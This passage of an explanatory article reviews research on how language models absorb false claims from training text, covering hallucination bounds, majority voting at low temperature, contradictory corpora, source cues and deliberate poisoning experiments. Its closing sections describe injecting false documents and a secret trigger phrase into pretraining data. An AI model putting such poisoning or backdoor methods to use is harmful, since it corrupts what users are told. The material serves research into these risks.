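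Under the bound, an error rate that low is possible only if the models were badly calibrated at high singleton rates, and their miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the model and the data, so they use the formula as a guide to the direction of the effect and do not check it strictly.

They then trained four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, subject of study, job and employer. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and lower rates again led to fewer false statements. In another test, they kept the singleton rate at 27.65% and deliberately miscalibrated a small T5 model by repeating 5% of the examples ten times for the last third of training. False statements fell by roughly 40%, and the model still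 completed prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" about as well as before.

The timing that worked for T5 worsened GPT-2's results, and GPT-2's design is closer to that of current chatbots. GPT-2 improved only when the repetition came at the start of training, and then by 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. That could account for part of the improvement, since a model that keeps returning to a few well-learned biographies has fewer chances to be wrong. All of the repeated examples were true, but repeating random pages from a real corpus would also strengthen myths.

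These results are strong evidence that rare facts cause errors in pretrained models and in small models trained in the same way, but they do not imply that a finished assistant must make the same errors. OpenAI's paper describes a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, which the bound allows because the program is not calibrated. Post-training can also make a chatbot less calibrated. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards. The bound therefore shows that a model must be less calibrated to avoid these errors, but it does not show how many errors a post-trained model will make. The paper attributes the remaining errors partly to tests that reward guessing.

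### Sampling and choosing the likeliest answer

The hypothetical corpus about the brain has the opposite problem from the one about birthdays. Its 100 documents all address a single question, and 60 are wrong. A model that learns these proportions exactly gives "10%" a probability of 0.6 and "nearly all of it" 0.4, which is called frequency matching. Pretraining encourages this when nothing else in the text helps predict which answer comes next. Trained models can depart from it, and *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports a preference for correct answers over equally frequent random errors.

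The model's accuracy then depends on how the software picks an answer from the probabilities. If the software samples, it draws each answer in proportion to its probability, so the model is right 40% of the time, the same accuracy as an average document. If the software always picks the most likely answer, the model repeats the myth every time.

Now suppose that the 60 wrong documents give 20 different figures, with three documents for each. Sampling is still right 40% of the time. But the correct answer now has a probability of 0.40 and each error only 0.03, so choosing the most likely answer is right every time.

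Developers can also choose a compromise with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 is plain sampling, and a temperature of 0 always gives the likeliest answer. At 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table shows how often the model is right, assuming each answer is a single token.

| Temperature | 60 documents share one error | 60 documents spread over 20 errors |
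|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 90% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

The average document is equally accurate in both columns, so the proportion of false text does not determine the model's accuracy. At low temperatures, accuracy depends on whether the false documents agree with each other. Choosing the most likely answer amounts to a majority vote among the documents, so it has the weaknesses of the majority policy described earlier.

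A vote cannot help with a birthday that the corpus never mentions, because there are no votes to count.

### Chess players and invented facts

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved the general version of this result in *Transcendence* (2024) and demonstrated it with chess. Their theory assumes that all sources cover the same range of questions, that training draws on each source equally, and that the model learns the mixture perfectly. When the model samples from this mixture, its expected score is the average of its sources' scores, which cannot be higher than the best source's score. At a low enough temperature, the model can do better than its best source if and only if the majority vote of the sources does better than that source.

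To test this, they trained models on games from the website Lichess, drawing on about a billion games from 2023. The models saw only the moves and results, not the rules or the players' ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player they had learned from.

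The gain came mostly from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that a low temperature works like a majority vote among the players. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder, but others blunder at different moments, so the most common move in a given position is often a good one.

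The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' moves were too similar for a vote to help, and they did find less variety in that group's games. They could measure variety only in positions that recur often, such as openings, so the explanation is tentative. They also say that their method removes errors, and that they have no evidence it produces new ideas that a human expert could not have had.

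Chess blunders differ from factual errors in that people seldom copy each other's blunders. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later tested the idea on facts, using a fictional world and 100 simulated writers who were each right about only 20% of its facts. The writers' errors were random and independent. GPT-2 trained on their paragraphs answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely answer, but scored close to the writers' own 20% when it sampled its answers. This is nearly the same as the case of the 40 documents that agree and the 60 whose answers scatter, except that the sources are less accurate.

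Abreu and colleagues accept that a majority vote fails when non-experts share a misconception, as they often do. They propose that a model can still be more accurate than its sources if people write mostly about what they know. In a second experiment, each writer knew 1% or 10% of the facts and was more likely to write about those. With enough writers, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. But the wrong facts were again random substitutions, so the experiment did not include a popular myth. In the hypothetical corpus, medical journals supply only 10 documents on the brain, and people with no special knowledge have written enough to outvote them.

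Shared errors can be very common in practice, at least when the voters are language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. The study tested votes among models rather than documents, but the models may well have learned some of their shared errors from similar text.

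The voting result and the bound on errors are both about what a model learns from predicting text, so neither proof determines how post-training will change its answers. Zhang and colleagues deliberately set post-training aside. Once developers have rewarded some answers over others, the model's most likely answer may not be the most common one in the corpus. A post-trained model could answer the brain question correctly even if wrong answers outnumber correct ones 60 to 40 in the corpus, or it could learn to prefer a popular error because the people rating its answers believed it.

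## Experiments that train models on contradictory text

The proof about voting assumes that a model learns the exact proportions of the answers in its corpus, but real models may not. If a model gives correct answers more often than they appear in its corpus, it could be more accurate than its text even when correct answers are not in the majority. To test this, researchers write a corpus that contradicts itself, train a model on it and measure which answers the model favours.

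### One correct solution and one wrong one

Konstantin Krestnikov ran the most thorough experiments of this kind for his paper *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. The latest version of the paper withdraws several claims made in the first. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appears twice in the corpus, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. No label marks which is which. One problem asks for the simplest form of 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x*, which is 2*x* + 15.

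He made two versions of the corpus. In one, each wrong solution contains a random slip, which might give 2*x* + 11. In the other, the wrong solutions consistently follow a false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*. This rule turns 3(2*x* + 5) into 6*x* + 5, so the final answer is always 2*x* + 5.

Researchers usually score such models by comparing the probability of the correct solution with the probability of one wrong solution. When errors are random, this makes the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a problem allows ten different errors, and the model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which error will occur. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.50 and each wrong solution 0.05. The correct solution is ten times as probable as any one wrong solution, so the model gets a perfect score, although it has only reproduced the proportions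 in its training text.

Krestnikov therefore compares the correct answer with every error that his software could have produced:

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + *P*(error 1) + … + *P*(error *n*))

For the model above, the share is 0.50 / (0.50 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.50. A model that assigned a probability of 0.54 to the correct answer and 0.036 to each of the ten slips would have a share of 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60, with the remaining 0.10 on other text. Frequency matching gives a share of 0.50 however many forms the errors take, so a higher share means that the model favors correct answers.

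### Random slips and consistent rules

The largest model in the main experiment had 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When the errors were random, the correct answer had an average share of 59.0%, and 59.4% in a second corpus with problems from a different generator. In the usual comparison with a single wrong solution, the correct one came out ahead in 87.4% of pairs. Models of this size do lean towards correct answers when the errors are random, but by about 9 points above chance rather than the roughly 37 points found in the pairwise comparison.

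The correct answer's share was 48.8% against the consistent false rule. The false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share was 49.3%. The correct answer had no advantage over the false rule at any of the four model sizes.

A likely reason is that correct solutions follow rules that work on many problems, while a model has to memorise each random error separately. A consistent false rule, however, is about as easy to learn as a true one. This explanation applies only where the truth follows a pattern, which excludes birthdays and the other facts the singleton bound covers.

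It is unclear how large a model must be to show the preference. On the main corpus, models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters had shares of 18.6% to 44.1%, partly because small models assign probability to errors that never occurred. When Krestnikov trained a model with 3.5 million parameters on only correct solutions to a related set of problems, its share was still 64.1%. On the second corpus, the preference was already visible at 12 million parameters.

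He also had the models write their own solutions, always choosing the most likely next character. The 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on the false rule. Part of this gap has the same cause as the voting result, which is that random errors are spread across different wrong answers.

The result for consistent errors was similar in ordinary prose. Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced names by a fixed scheme in which every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mixture of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs. He could not calculate this share for random replacements because a paragraph with eight names has too many possible false versions.

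### When the false rule is more common

In the experiments above, correct and wrong solutions were equally common. Krestnikov also varied the proportions, using models with 3.5 million parameters. When 60% of solutions followed the false rule, the models ranked the false answer above the correct one in 72% of pairs. That share rose to 85% when 70% of solutions followed the rule, and to 90% when 80% did. The flaw in pairwise scoring does not affect these results, because the rule gives only one wrong answer to each problem.

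The 72% is the share of problems on which the models preferred the false answer, not the probability they gave it on each problem. A model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would give the false answer a probability of 0.60 every time, and so would prefer it in 100% of pairs. These small models fell short of that, but a modest majority in the training text was still enough to make them usually prefer a consistent falsehood.

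When random errors outnumber correct solutions in the training text, models favour the errors less than their frequency would suggest. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched these frequencies would give the correct answer a share of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter models gave it 36%.

### Errors that a model can predict

A consistent rule makes errors predictable, and Krestnikov tested whether predictability is what matters. Each wrong solution adds a number to the result of a multiplication. In one corpus, the last digit of a number in the problem determines how much to add, according to a fixed table with ten entries. If the table assigns 4 to the digit 2, for example, the wrong answer to 12 × 3 is always 40, and a model can learn the pattern. In another corpus, the wrong answer is chosen at random from a list of about 17 or 18 for each problem. Krestnikov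 used that same list to score both kinds of model.

The table gives the correct answer's share on new problems, by number of parameters. M stands for million and B for billion.

| Wrong answers in the corpus | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One fixed rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Chosen by one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

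When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, a harder pattern to learn, the share was 47.6% to 49.2%. When it depended on all the numbers in the problem, no model learned the pattern, and the share was 53% to 56%, about the same as for random errors.

The safer conclusion from a share below 50% is that the correct answer loses its advantage when the errors are predictable, not that models prefer predictable falsehoods to the truth. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was still 65.1% when Krestnikov compared it only with the wrong answer that the digit picked out. The rest of the deficit came from other wrong answers on the list, so the model may have been less sure of its arithmetic. The corpora also differed in which problems they contained.

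### Withdrawn claims and an exception

The "compression" in the title refers to Krestnikov's original explanation. Training a model to predict text is mathematically equivalent to training it to compress text, and a simple set of rules compresses better than a long list of unrelated mistakes. He inferred that the more complicated a false system was, the more strongly models would favor the truth.

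Krestnikov's later tests undermined this claim. In the first version, he had replaced one false rule with two and chosen between them at random for each problem. The correct answer then won 79% of pairs, up from 47%, but this apparent support arose only because the two rules divided the false probability between them. The correct answer's share of the probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. A second test, with false rules that stored between 1 and 64 constants, failed in the same way. Krestnikov now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments rather than a mechanism they measured. He also withdrew the claim that models favour consistent errors over the truth, which was an effect of length. He no longer claims that the preference for truth appears at every model size.

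The simplest rule in the second test is an exception to the finding about consistent rules. It adds a constant to the first multiplication in a solution and leaves the other steps correct. The correct answer had a share of 55.6% against this rule at 86 million parameters, and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no measured explanation, but the correct steps in the same solutions may count against the rule. Another of his experiments is consistent with this. When he added checks to the tasks that connected the false rules to other mathematics, the smallest models preferred the correct answer in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%, though he did not calculate the share in that experiment.

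These models are very small by current standards, and almost all of the evidence comes from school mathematics, where, unlike in history or medicine, one set of rules settles every answer. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, but his experiments show that training to predict text does not by itself favour truth over a consistent falsehood.

### Groups of sources that tend to be right

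Krestnikov's corpora gave no information about who wrote each solution. On the web, a reader can often tell a medical journal from a conspiracy site by its style or its other claims, and a model might learn to do the same. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group sources with similar features into "personas". If accurate sources resemble each other, the model can recognise a passage as the work of a truthful persona and continue it truthfully, even on a topic it has not seen that source discuss.

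The researchers tested the idea with invented arithmetic. Each line of the corpus named a source and gave an equation. Each operator symbol had two possible meanings, one of which the researchers called true. For example, a symbol between 3 and 2 would give 5 if it meant addition and 1 if it meant subtraction. Sources A and B nearly always used the true meanings of four operators, and source C nearly always used the false ones. Four more sources, D to G, appeared with only three of the operators. The researchers then asked the model how each of these sources would use the remaining operator.

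The model's answers about the fourth operator were true for G, which had been right about the other three, and false for D, which had been wrong about them. In a second corpus, A, B and C were each right about only two operators, and these pairs overlapped little. With that corpus, the model's answers were false even for G, because the source most similar to G was wrong about the fourth operator. A model can therefore generalize from a source's record to a new topic, but only if sources that are right about one thing tend to be right about others.

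However, the researchers chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true. Nothing in the arithmetic favoured the meaning they chose, and the model extended D's errors as readily as G's correct answers. The experiment shows that models can learn which sources go together, but not that they can tell which group is right.

Joshi and colleagues took Alpaca, a model that had already learned from ordinary text, and trained it further on true answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. When they tested it on other questions from the same set, the share of answers they judged truthful rose from 31.7% to 58.0%. Training on false answers instead reduced the share to 6.7%, and training on ordinary trivia reduced it to 15.2%. Since the test questions concerned different facts, the model had probably learned what kind of answer to give rather than the answers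 themselves. But "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, which could account for part of the gain. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, the share rose only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error.

A later study makes the persona explanation look less secure. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested copies of Olmo 3 saved at different points in pretraining. Each prompt gave obvious claims with correct labels, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labeled false. The model then had to label claims whose truth is surprising, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Some copies labeled these claims by whether they were true, and others by whether they sounded true. The model switched back and forth between the two as pretraining continued, while its scores on ordinary tests stayed stable.

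Wen and colleagues also gave the model about a hundred innocuous facts about Hitler without naming him. The larger Olmo 3 model identified him about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens of pretraining onwards. But its accuracy on further questions, such as the name of his doctor, varied between 20% and 95% from one saved copy to the next. A model may connect the facts about a persona at one point in training and fail to do so shortly afterwards, so a test of a single finished model, such as Alpaca, is weak evidence about models in general.

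### Style and agreement with other texts

Joshi and colleagues leave open which features a model uses to group its sources. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested an obvious candidate, style, in *Formality is Favored*. They trained Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. One of them, Olivia Hamilton, was born in Nanjing in 2012 according to a newspaper-style text, but in Paris in 1803 according to a text that begins "Once upon a time". Each person had five biographies in each style, so neither version was more common.

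After training, the model gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novel version in 63.9% of comparisons. It also gave newspapers a higher probability than social media in 60.7% of comparisons, and correct spelling a higher probability than poor spelling in 59.5%. The advantage of newspapers over novels did not depend on the style of the test sentences, since the figure was 64.8% when they were written like a novel. In another family of models, the advantage of newspapers over social media grew with model size.

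These effects are modest. Li and colleagues suspected that the model favors a style because texts in that style usually agree with other texts. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers. For some people in the corpus, the two groups disagreed, and nine out of ten additional biographies supported the first group. Other people had only two biographies, one from each group. The model learned to favor the first group for these people too. When the additional biographies were evenly split, it showed almost no preference.

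The same method could undo the preference for newspapers, which disappeared when additional biographies supported newspapers and novels equally often, and reversed when nine in ten supported the novels. This resembles truth discovery and has the same weakness when many sources share a mistake. The experiments used further training of an existing model on artificial text, so they show that a model can acquire such a preference this way, but not that pretraining produces it the same way.

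### Labels that identify the source

A source's name can also act as a label when the sources don't differ in style. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) used random strings of letters as labels. The researchers gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements matching aliases to people, such as that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. One label always came before correct statements, and another always came before false ones. The corpus also contained questions and answers about the aliases, which showed which statements were right.

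In a second stage, the model read new statements, some with each label, but no questions that could confirm or contradict them. It later answered questions about the new aliases better if their statements had carried the reliable label. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from each source in the second stage. The difference was small, but larger in bigger models. In one test, the model did even better with a third label it had never seen, which the researchers could not explain.

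Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a much larger effect, but they measured how much a model remembers, not which of two claims it accepts. They trained models on invented biographies. One-eighth of the text was useful, with each fact appearing 100 times. The rest was junk about 100 million other people, who each appeared less than once on average. The junk did not contradict the useful text, but it cut the amount of useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of up to 20. When every useful passage began with a special symbol, the reduction was only a factor of 2. Junk that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did not reduce it.

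One suggestion is to add website names to real training text, so that a model can learn which sites are rich in knowledge. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) partly supports this idea. It reports that models learn more efficiently when each document comes with its web address, but that random codes work equally well in place of the addresses. The benefit therefore comes from knowing which documents come from the same site, and the model does not need to recognise a name like Wikipedia.

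Labels that rate quality help less reliably than web addresses do. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), models trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, while labels for educational quality or topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that such labels do help if they are fine-grained enough. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can also do harm, because models trained with them were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt.

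These four studies measured training speed or general performance, not which side of a contradiction the model took. The best evidence that source labels affect what a model accepts as true still comes from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who found a small effect, and from Li and colleagues, who used invented newspapers.

### Conflicting documents in a prompt

It is much easier to put two conflicting documents in a prompt and ask a trained model which is right than to train a model on them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) did this in *Whose Facts Win?* with 13 open models and 7,440 pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, places and organisations. They attributed each claim to an invented source and measured how much the attribution changed the model's answer. Eleven of the models favoured claims attributed to both government agencies and newspapers over those attributed to private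 individuals and social media users.

All the models reversed this preference when the same social media user's claim appeared twice, preferring it to the government's claim. The repetition shifted the preference by an average of 30 percentage points. When two different users supported the claim but the text appeared only once, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's claim. The models were evidently responding to repeated text and not to the number of sources. Asking them to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but in most cases did not restore the original preference.

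A model can prefer better sources and still use bad ones. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models a question whose answer appeared only in an unreliable document, such as a piece of fan fiction, and told them to ignore untrustworthy sources and admit ignorance if they had to. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, took the answer from the fan fiction 99.8% of the time. When an encyclopedia article gave a different answer, o3's error rate was only 2.8%. In another test, two articles disagreed about the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the one from Reuters as more trustworthy, but still answered that it did not know.

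Experiments that put contradictory documents in a prompt are weaker evidence about training. The prompt places the documents side by side, usually with their sources, while in pretraining they may be billions of words apart with no source given. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that several documents on one subject rarely appear together during training. A finished model's behaviour also reflects its post-training, and its training text may have included many statements that official statistics are more reliable than social media. The model could apply that generalisation to a prompt without having given official sources more weight when it learned its facts. Repetition in a prompt also affects only the model's immediate calculations, while repetition in a training corpus changes its parameters.

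### Which false text survives

The training experiments suggest that a model is more likely to learn a false claim when it is common, when it is consistent, and when it looks like it comes from a reliable source. The evidence is best for frequency, since Krestnikov's models usually followed even a 60% majority if the false answers were consistent. The evidence for consistency is also good, but it comes mostly from mathematics and has one unexplained exception. Looking reliable has a smaller effect, and that effect partly depends on frequency, since Li and colleagues reversed it by changing which style agreed with the majority.

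In the hypothetical corpus about the brain, the myth has the first two advantages, but the correction has the better sources. It is unclear whether better sources would outweigh those advantages, because Li and colleagues measured the effect of style only when the two sides had equal numbers of texts or one side outnumbered the other nine to one.

Propaganda can have all three advantages. State media often repeat the same claims in the style of ordinary news, and in a language like Uyghur, where they supply a large share of web pages, few other pages may contradict them. Repeated copies of one official story could therefore do more damage than a larger number of careless mistakes scattered across blogs.

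## Experiments that add false documents to a model's training

Krestnikov's models learned from a corpus that contradicted itself from the start, so they never had a settled answer that false documents could change. A commercial model has usually learned the correct answer from many other documents before it is trained on a false one. Researchers study this case by continuing to train an existing model on text that contains false statements, or by training a new model on an ordinary corpus with a small amount of false text added.

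### Matched true and false documents

To measure the effect of training a model on falsehoods, researchers need to compare it with a copy trained on similar true statements, because further training on almost any narrow set of documents changes a model. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-9B on false statements about capital cities. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects, fell by 4.39 percentage points. A second copy, which they trained on true statements about the same capitals, lost only 0.31 points less. That difference is within the margin of error, so the falsehoods caused little or none of the loss.

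The second copy is a matched control. Both copies start from the same model and train on the same number of sentences, in the same order and from the same templates, but one gets "The capital of France is Paris" where the other gets "The capital of France is Berlin". Training runs on identical text also differ slightly by chance, so for some models Tian and Rizoiu trained a third copy on the true sentences with a different random seed. If the first two copies differ by clearly more than this chance variation, the difference must come from the false sentences.

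### A game about capital cities

In most studies of false training text, researchers only ask the model about the altered fact. Tian and Rizoiu invented a guessing game to test whether the model would also use the false fact when a decision depended on it. A board shows eight city cards: a country's true capital, the false capital from training and six other cities. A simple program has to pick the capital using only information from the model, which cannot see the board. The program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?"

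Each card has its own pattern of seven correct answers, and the program picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. Any two patterns differ on four of the seven questions, so a single wrong answer never changes the pick. Berlin's pattern is closer than Paris's only if the model's answers match Berlin's on at least three of the four questions where the two differ. The program's rule is fixed, so the pick can change only if the answers do.

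The researchers trained each of eight open models five times, adding 1,000 sentences for each altered capital. In the direct test, they checked whether the model gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Picks false capital in game: true training | Picks false capital in game: false training | Game accuracy: true training | Game accuracy: false training |
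|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
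| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

The false capital won 95.8% to 100% of the direct comparisons, but in the game the models picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than their controls did. The game's tolerance for single errors explains part of the gap, but most of it was already present in the individual answers. On one question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model gave the answer that fit the false one on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for the truthfully trained copies. When choosing directly among all eight names, the same model picked the false capital 94.5% of the time. The false sentences changed how the model completed a sentence about France's capital far more than how it judged whether that capital belonged to a group of cities.

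Training on false documents also caused errors that look unrelated to them. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it picked the false capital only 10.3 points more often, so a test that checked only for that answer would miss most of the drop. If some of a model's answers fit the true capital, Paris, and others fit the false one, Berlin, the city that best matches them overall may be a third one, such as Madrid.

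### Facts that pass the direct test

A model can answer a direct question correctly even after false documents have changed it. Tian and Rizoiu trained the two smallest Qwen models on text that included 465 true sentences about each country. When they added 1,000 false sentences, which made up 68% of the statements about the altered capital, the models preferred the false answer every time. When they added 500, or 52% of the statements, the models preferred the false answer in only 18 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three training runs).

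The other 15 cases passed the direct test. Yet in the smallest model they accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the model picked correctly after true training but chose the false capital after false training. This happened because false training had nearly eliminated the true capital's lead in probability. In these cases, the truthfully trained copy gave the true capital, on average, about 100 million times the probability of the false one, measured per token. After false training the ratio was about 1.16, a change that a test recording only the more probable answer would miss.

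### Correcting the false statements

Further training on clean text, which a developer might try as a remedy, did not weaken the false facts when Tian and Rizoiu tested it. Their text did not mention the affected countries, and the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

The researchers also tried to correct models by training them on the true facts, after false sentences had replaced every true sentence about the chosen capitals. The corrected models preferred the right capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from picking cards at random. Control models that had seen only true statements before the same correction scored 88.4%.

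The false training seems to have left these models in a state where the correction damaged their ability to use what they knew about capitals. That is a serious fault, but the details suggest it is different from a hidden belief in the false capitals. Before the correction, the models had scored between 81.1% and 93.5% in the game. After it, they picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. Their answers had almost no connection with the questions, since they answered "true" 50.1% of the time when that was right and 49.0% of the time when it was wrong.

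The result comes from three training runs of one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers had planned to test nine combinations of model and type of fact. They dropped six before any false training because the truthful copies could not play the game well enough. In two more, some of the truthful copies also played badly after correction, so the false training may not have caused the poor play. When the false sentences were added to the true ones instead of replacing them, correction did much less harm, lowering game accuracy from 88.8% to 82.7%. A real corpus is unlikely to omit the true capital of France, so this milder result is probably the better guide to real training.

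### Arson arrests in the Australian bushfires

Real misinformation is usually more complicated than a swapped name. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during the bushfires in New South Wales. Police had reported taking legal action, including cautions, against 183 people and charging 24 over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. The posts overstated the number of alleged arsonists and described all the legal action as arrests.

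Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a small Qwen model (the paper's main text and appendix name different versions) on the posts, on corrected versions of the posts, or on neutral text. The posts made up only 1.76% of the training text. In each of three training runs, the researchers used 12 prompts to request summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The claim that people had been arrested for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers from copies trained on the posts, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Ten of the 12 prompts did not mention arson, and 13 of the 15 claims came in answers to those prompts.

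Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. The others gave figures such as 13 or 133, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers. To find out which part of the posts mattered, the researchers wrote passages that varied the number (24 or 183) and the wording ("charged" or "arrested for arson") separately. They found that the model learned the number and the story separately. With the arrest wording, 7 of 12 answers mentioned arson arrests when the passages gave the correct number, and 8 of 12 did when they gave the false one. With the charges wording, no answers mentioned arson arrests, even when the passages gave the false number, although 5 of 12 answers then repeated "183".

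The researchers also asked how many people had been charged, and used a fixed rule to turn each answer into a decision, such as whether the number exceeded 100. Between an early and a late point in training on the posts, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96, mostly because "133" had replaced "183". The posts cannot account for all of these errors, since the neutral copies also tended to answer 133 and made 68 wrong decisions, compared with 48 for the corrected copies.

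Training on true text did not guarantee true answers. The copies trained on corrected posts gave a wrong number of charges in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as those trained on the false posts. Putting the correct legal categories in the prompt worked better, and removed the arson arrests from all 12 answers tested. The contrast with the controls is clear, but the exact rates are not reliable. The study covers one story and a few dozen answers per condition, and the number of answers that asserted arson varied from two to eight out of 12 between training runs.

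### How much false text it takes

In the capital game with 1,000 added sentences, false statements made up about 35% of the training text for the two smallest models. No developer would knowingly use such a corpus, so the effect of lower shares matters more for real systems. That effect depends heavily on which body of text the share is measured against.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models and tested them on 52 well-established facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest-running animal. The added training text contained only passages about these facts, and some passages gave a plausible wrong answer, such as the tiger. When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer to 5% to 9% of questions. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the passages were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. The abstract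 gives the figure of over 55% for all proportions from 50% upwards, but the paper's detailed results contradict this.

An even split between true and false passages therefore did not produce an even split in the answers, probably because the models had already learned the facts in their original pretraining and were already more likely to give the true answer. Even when every new passage was false, the largest model gave the false answer only about 64% of the time. The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25% to 35% throughout, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones.

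Churina and colleagues report that a model's answers about individual facts tended to flip suddenly after a long period without change. Surprisingly, they also found that answers about common and concrete facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones. The effect carried over only partly to Russian. Correct answers became rarer in both Russian and English as training went on, but the Russian answers more often became unclear instead of repeating the falsehood.

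### False claims that survive post-training

These experiments changed models that had already finished training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead added false text during pretraining and then turned the models into assistants. They trained models of five sizes, up to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from the open corpus Dolma. In one condition, 0.1% of the text consisted of exchanges that consistently favoured one side of a comparison. Some comparisons were between products, such as HP and Epson printers. Others had a factual answer, and the added text always gave the wrong one, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant.

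The researchers tested the models after post-training, using questions with new wording, and compared them with models that had gone through the same stages without the false text. At every size, the models trained on the false text still favoured the false answers more than the comparison models did. The paper shows the size of the effect only in charts, on a scale that ends at 25 percentage points, so in many comparisons the preferred answer did not change. An even lower share, 0.001%, was enough to make a model write gibberish in response to a secret phrase, but that figure does not apply to false beliefs.

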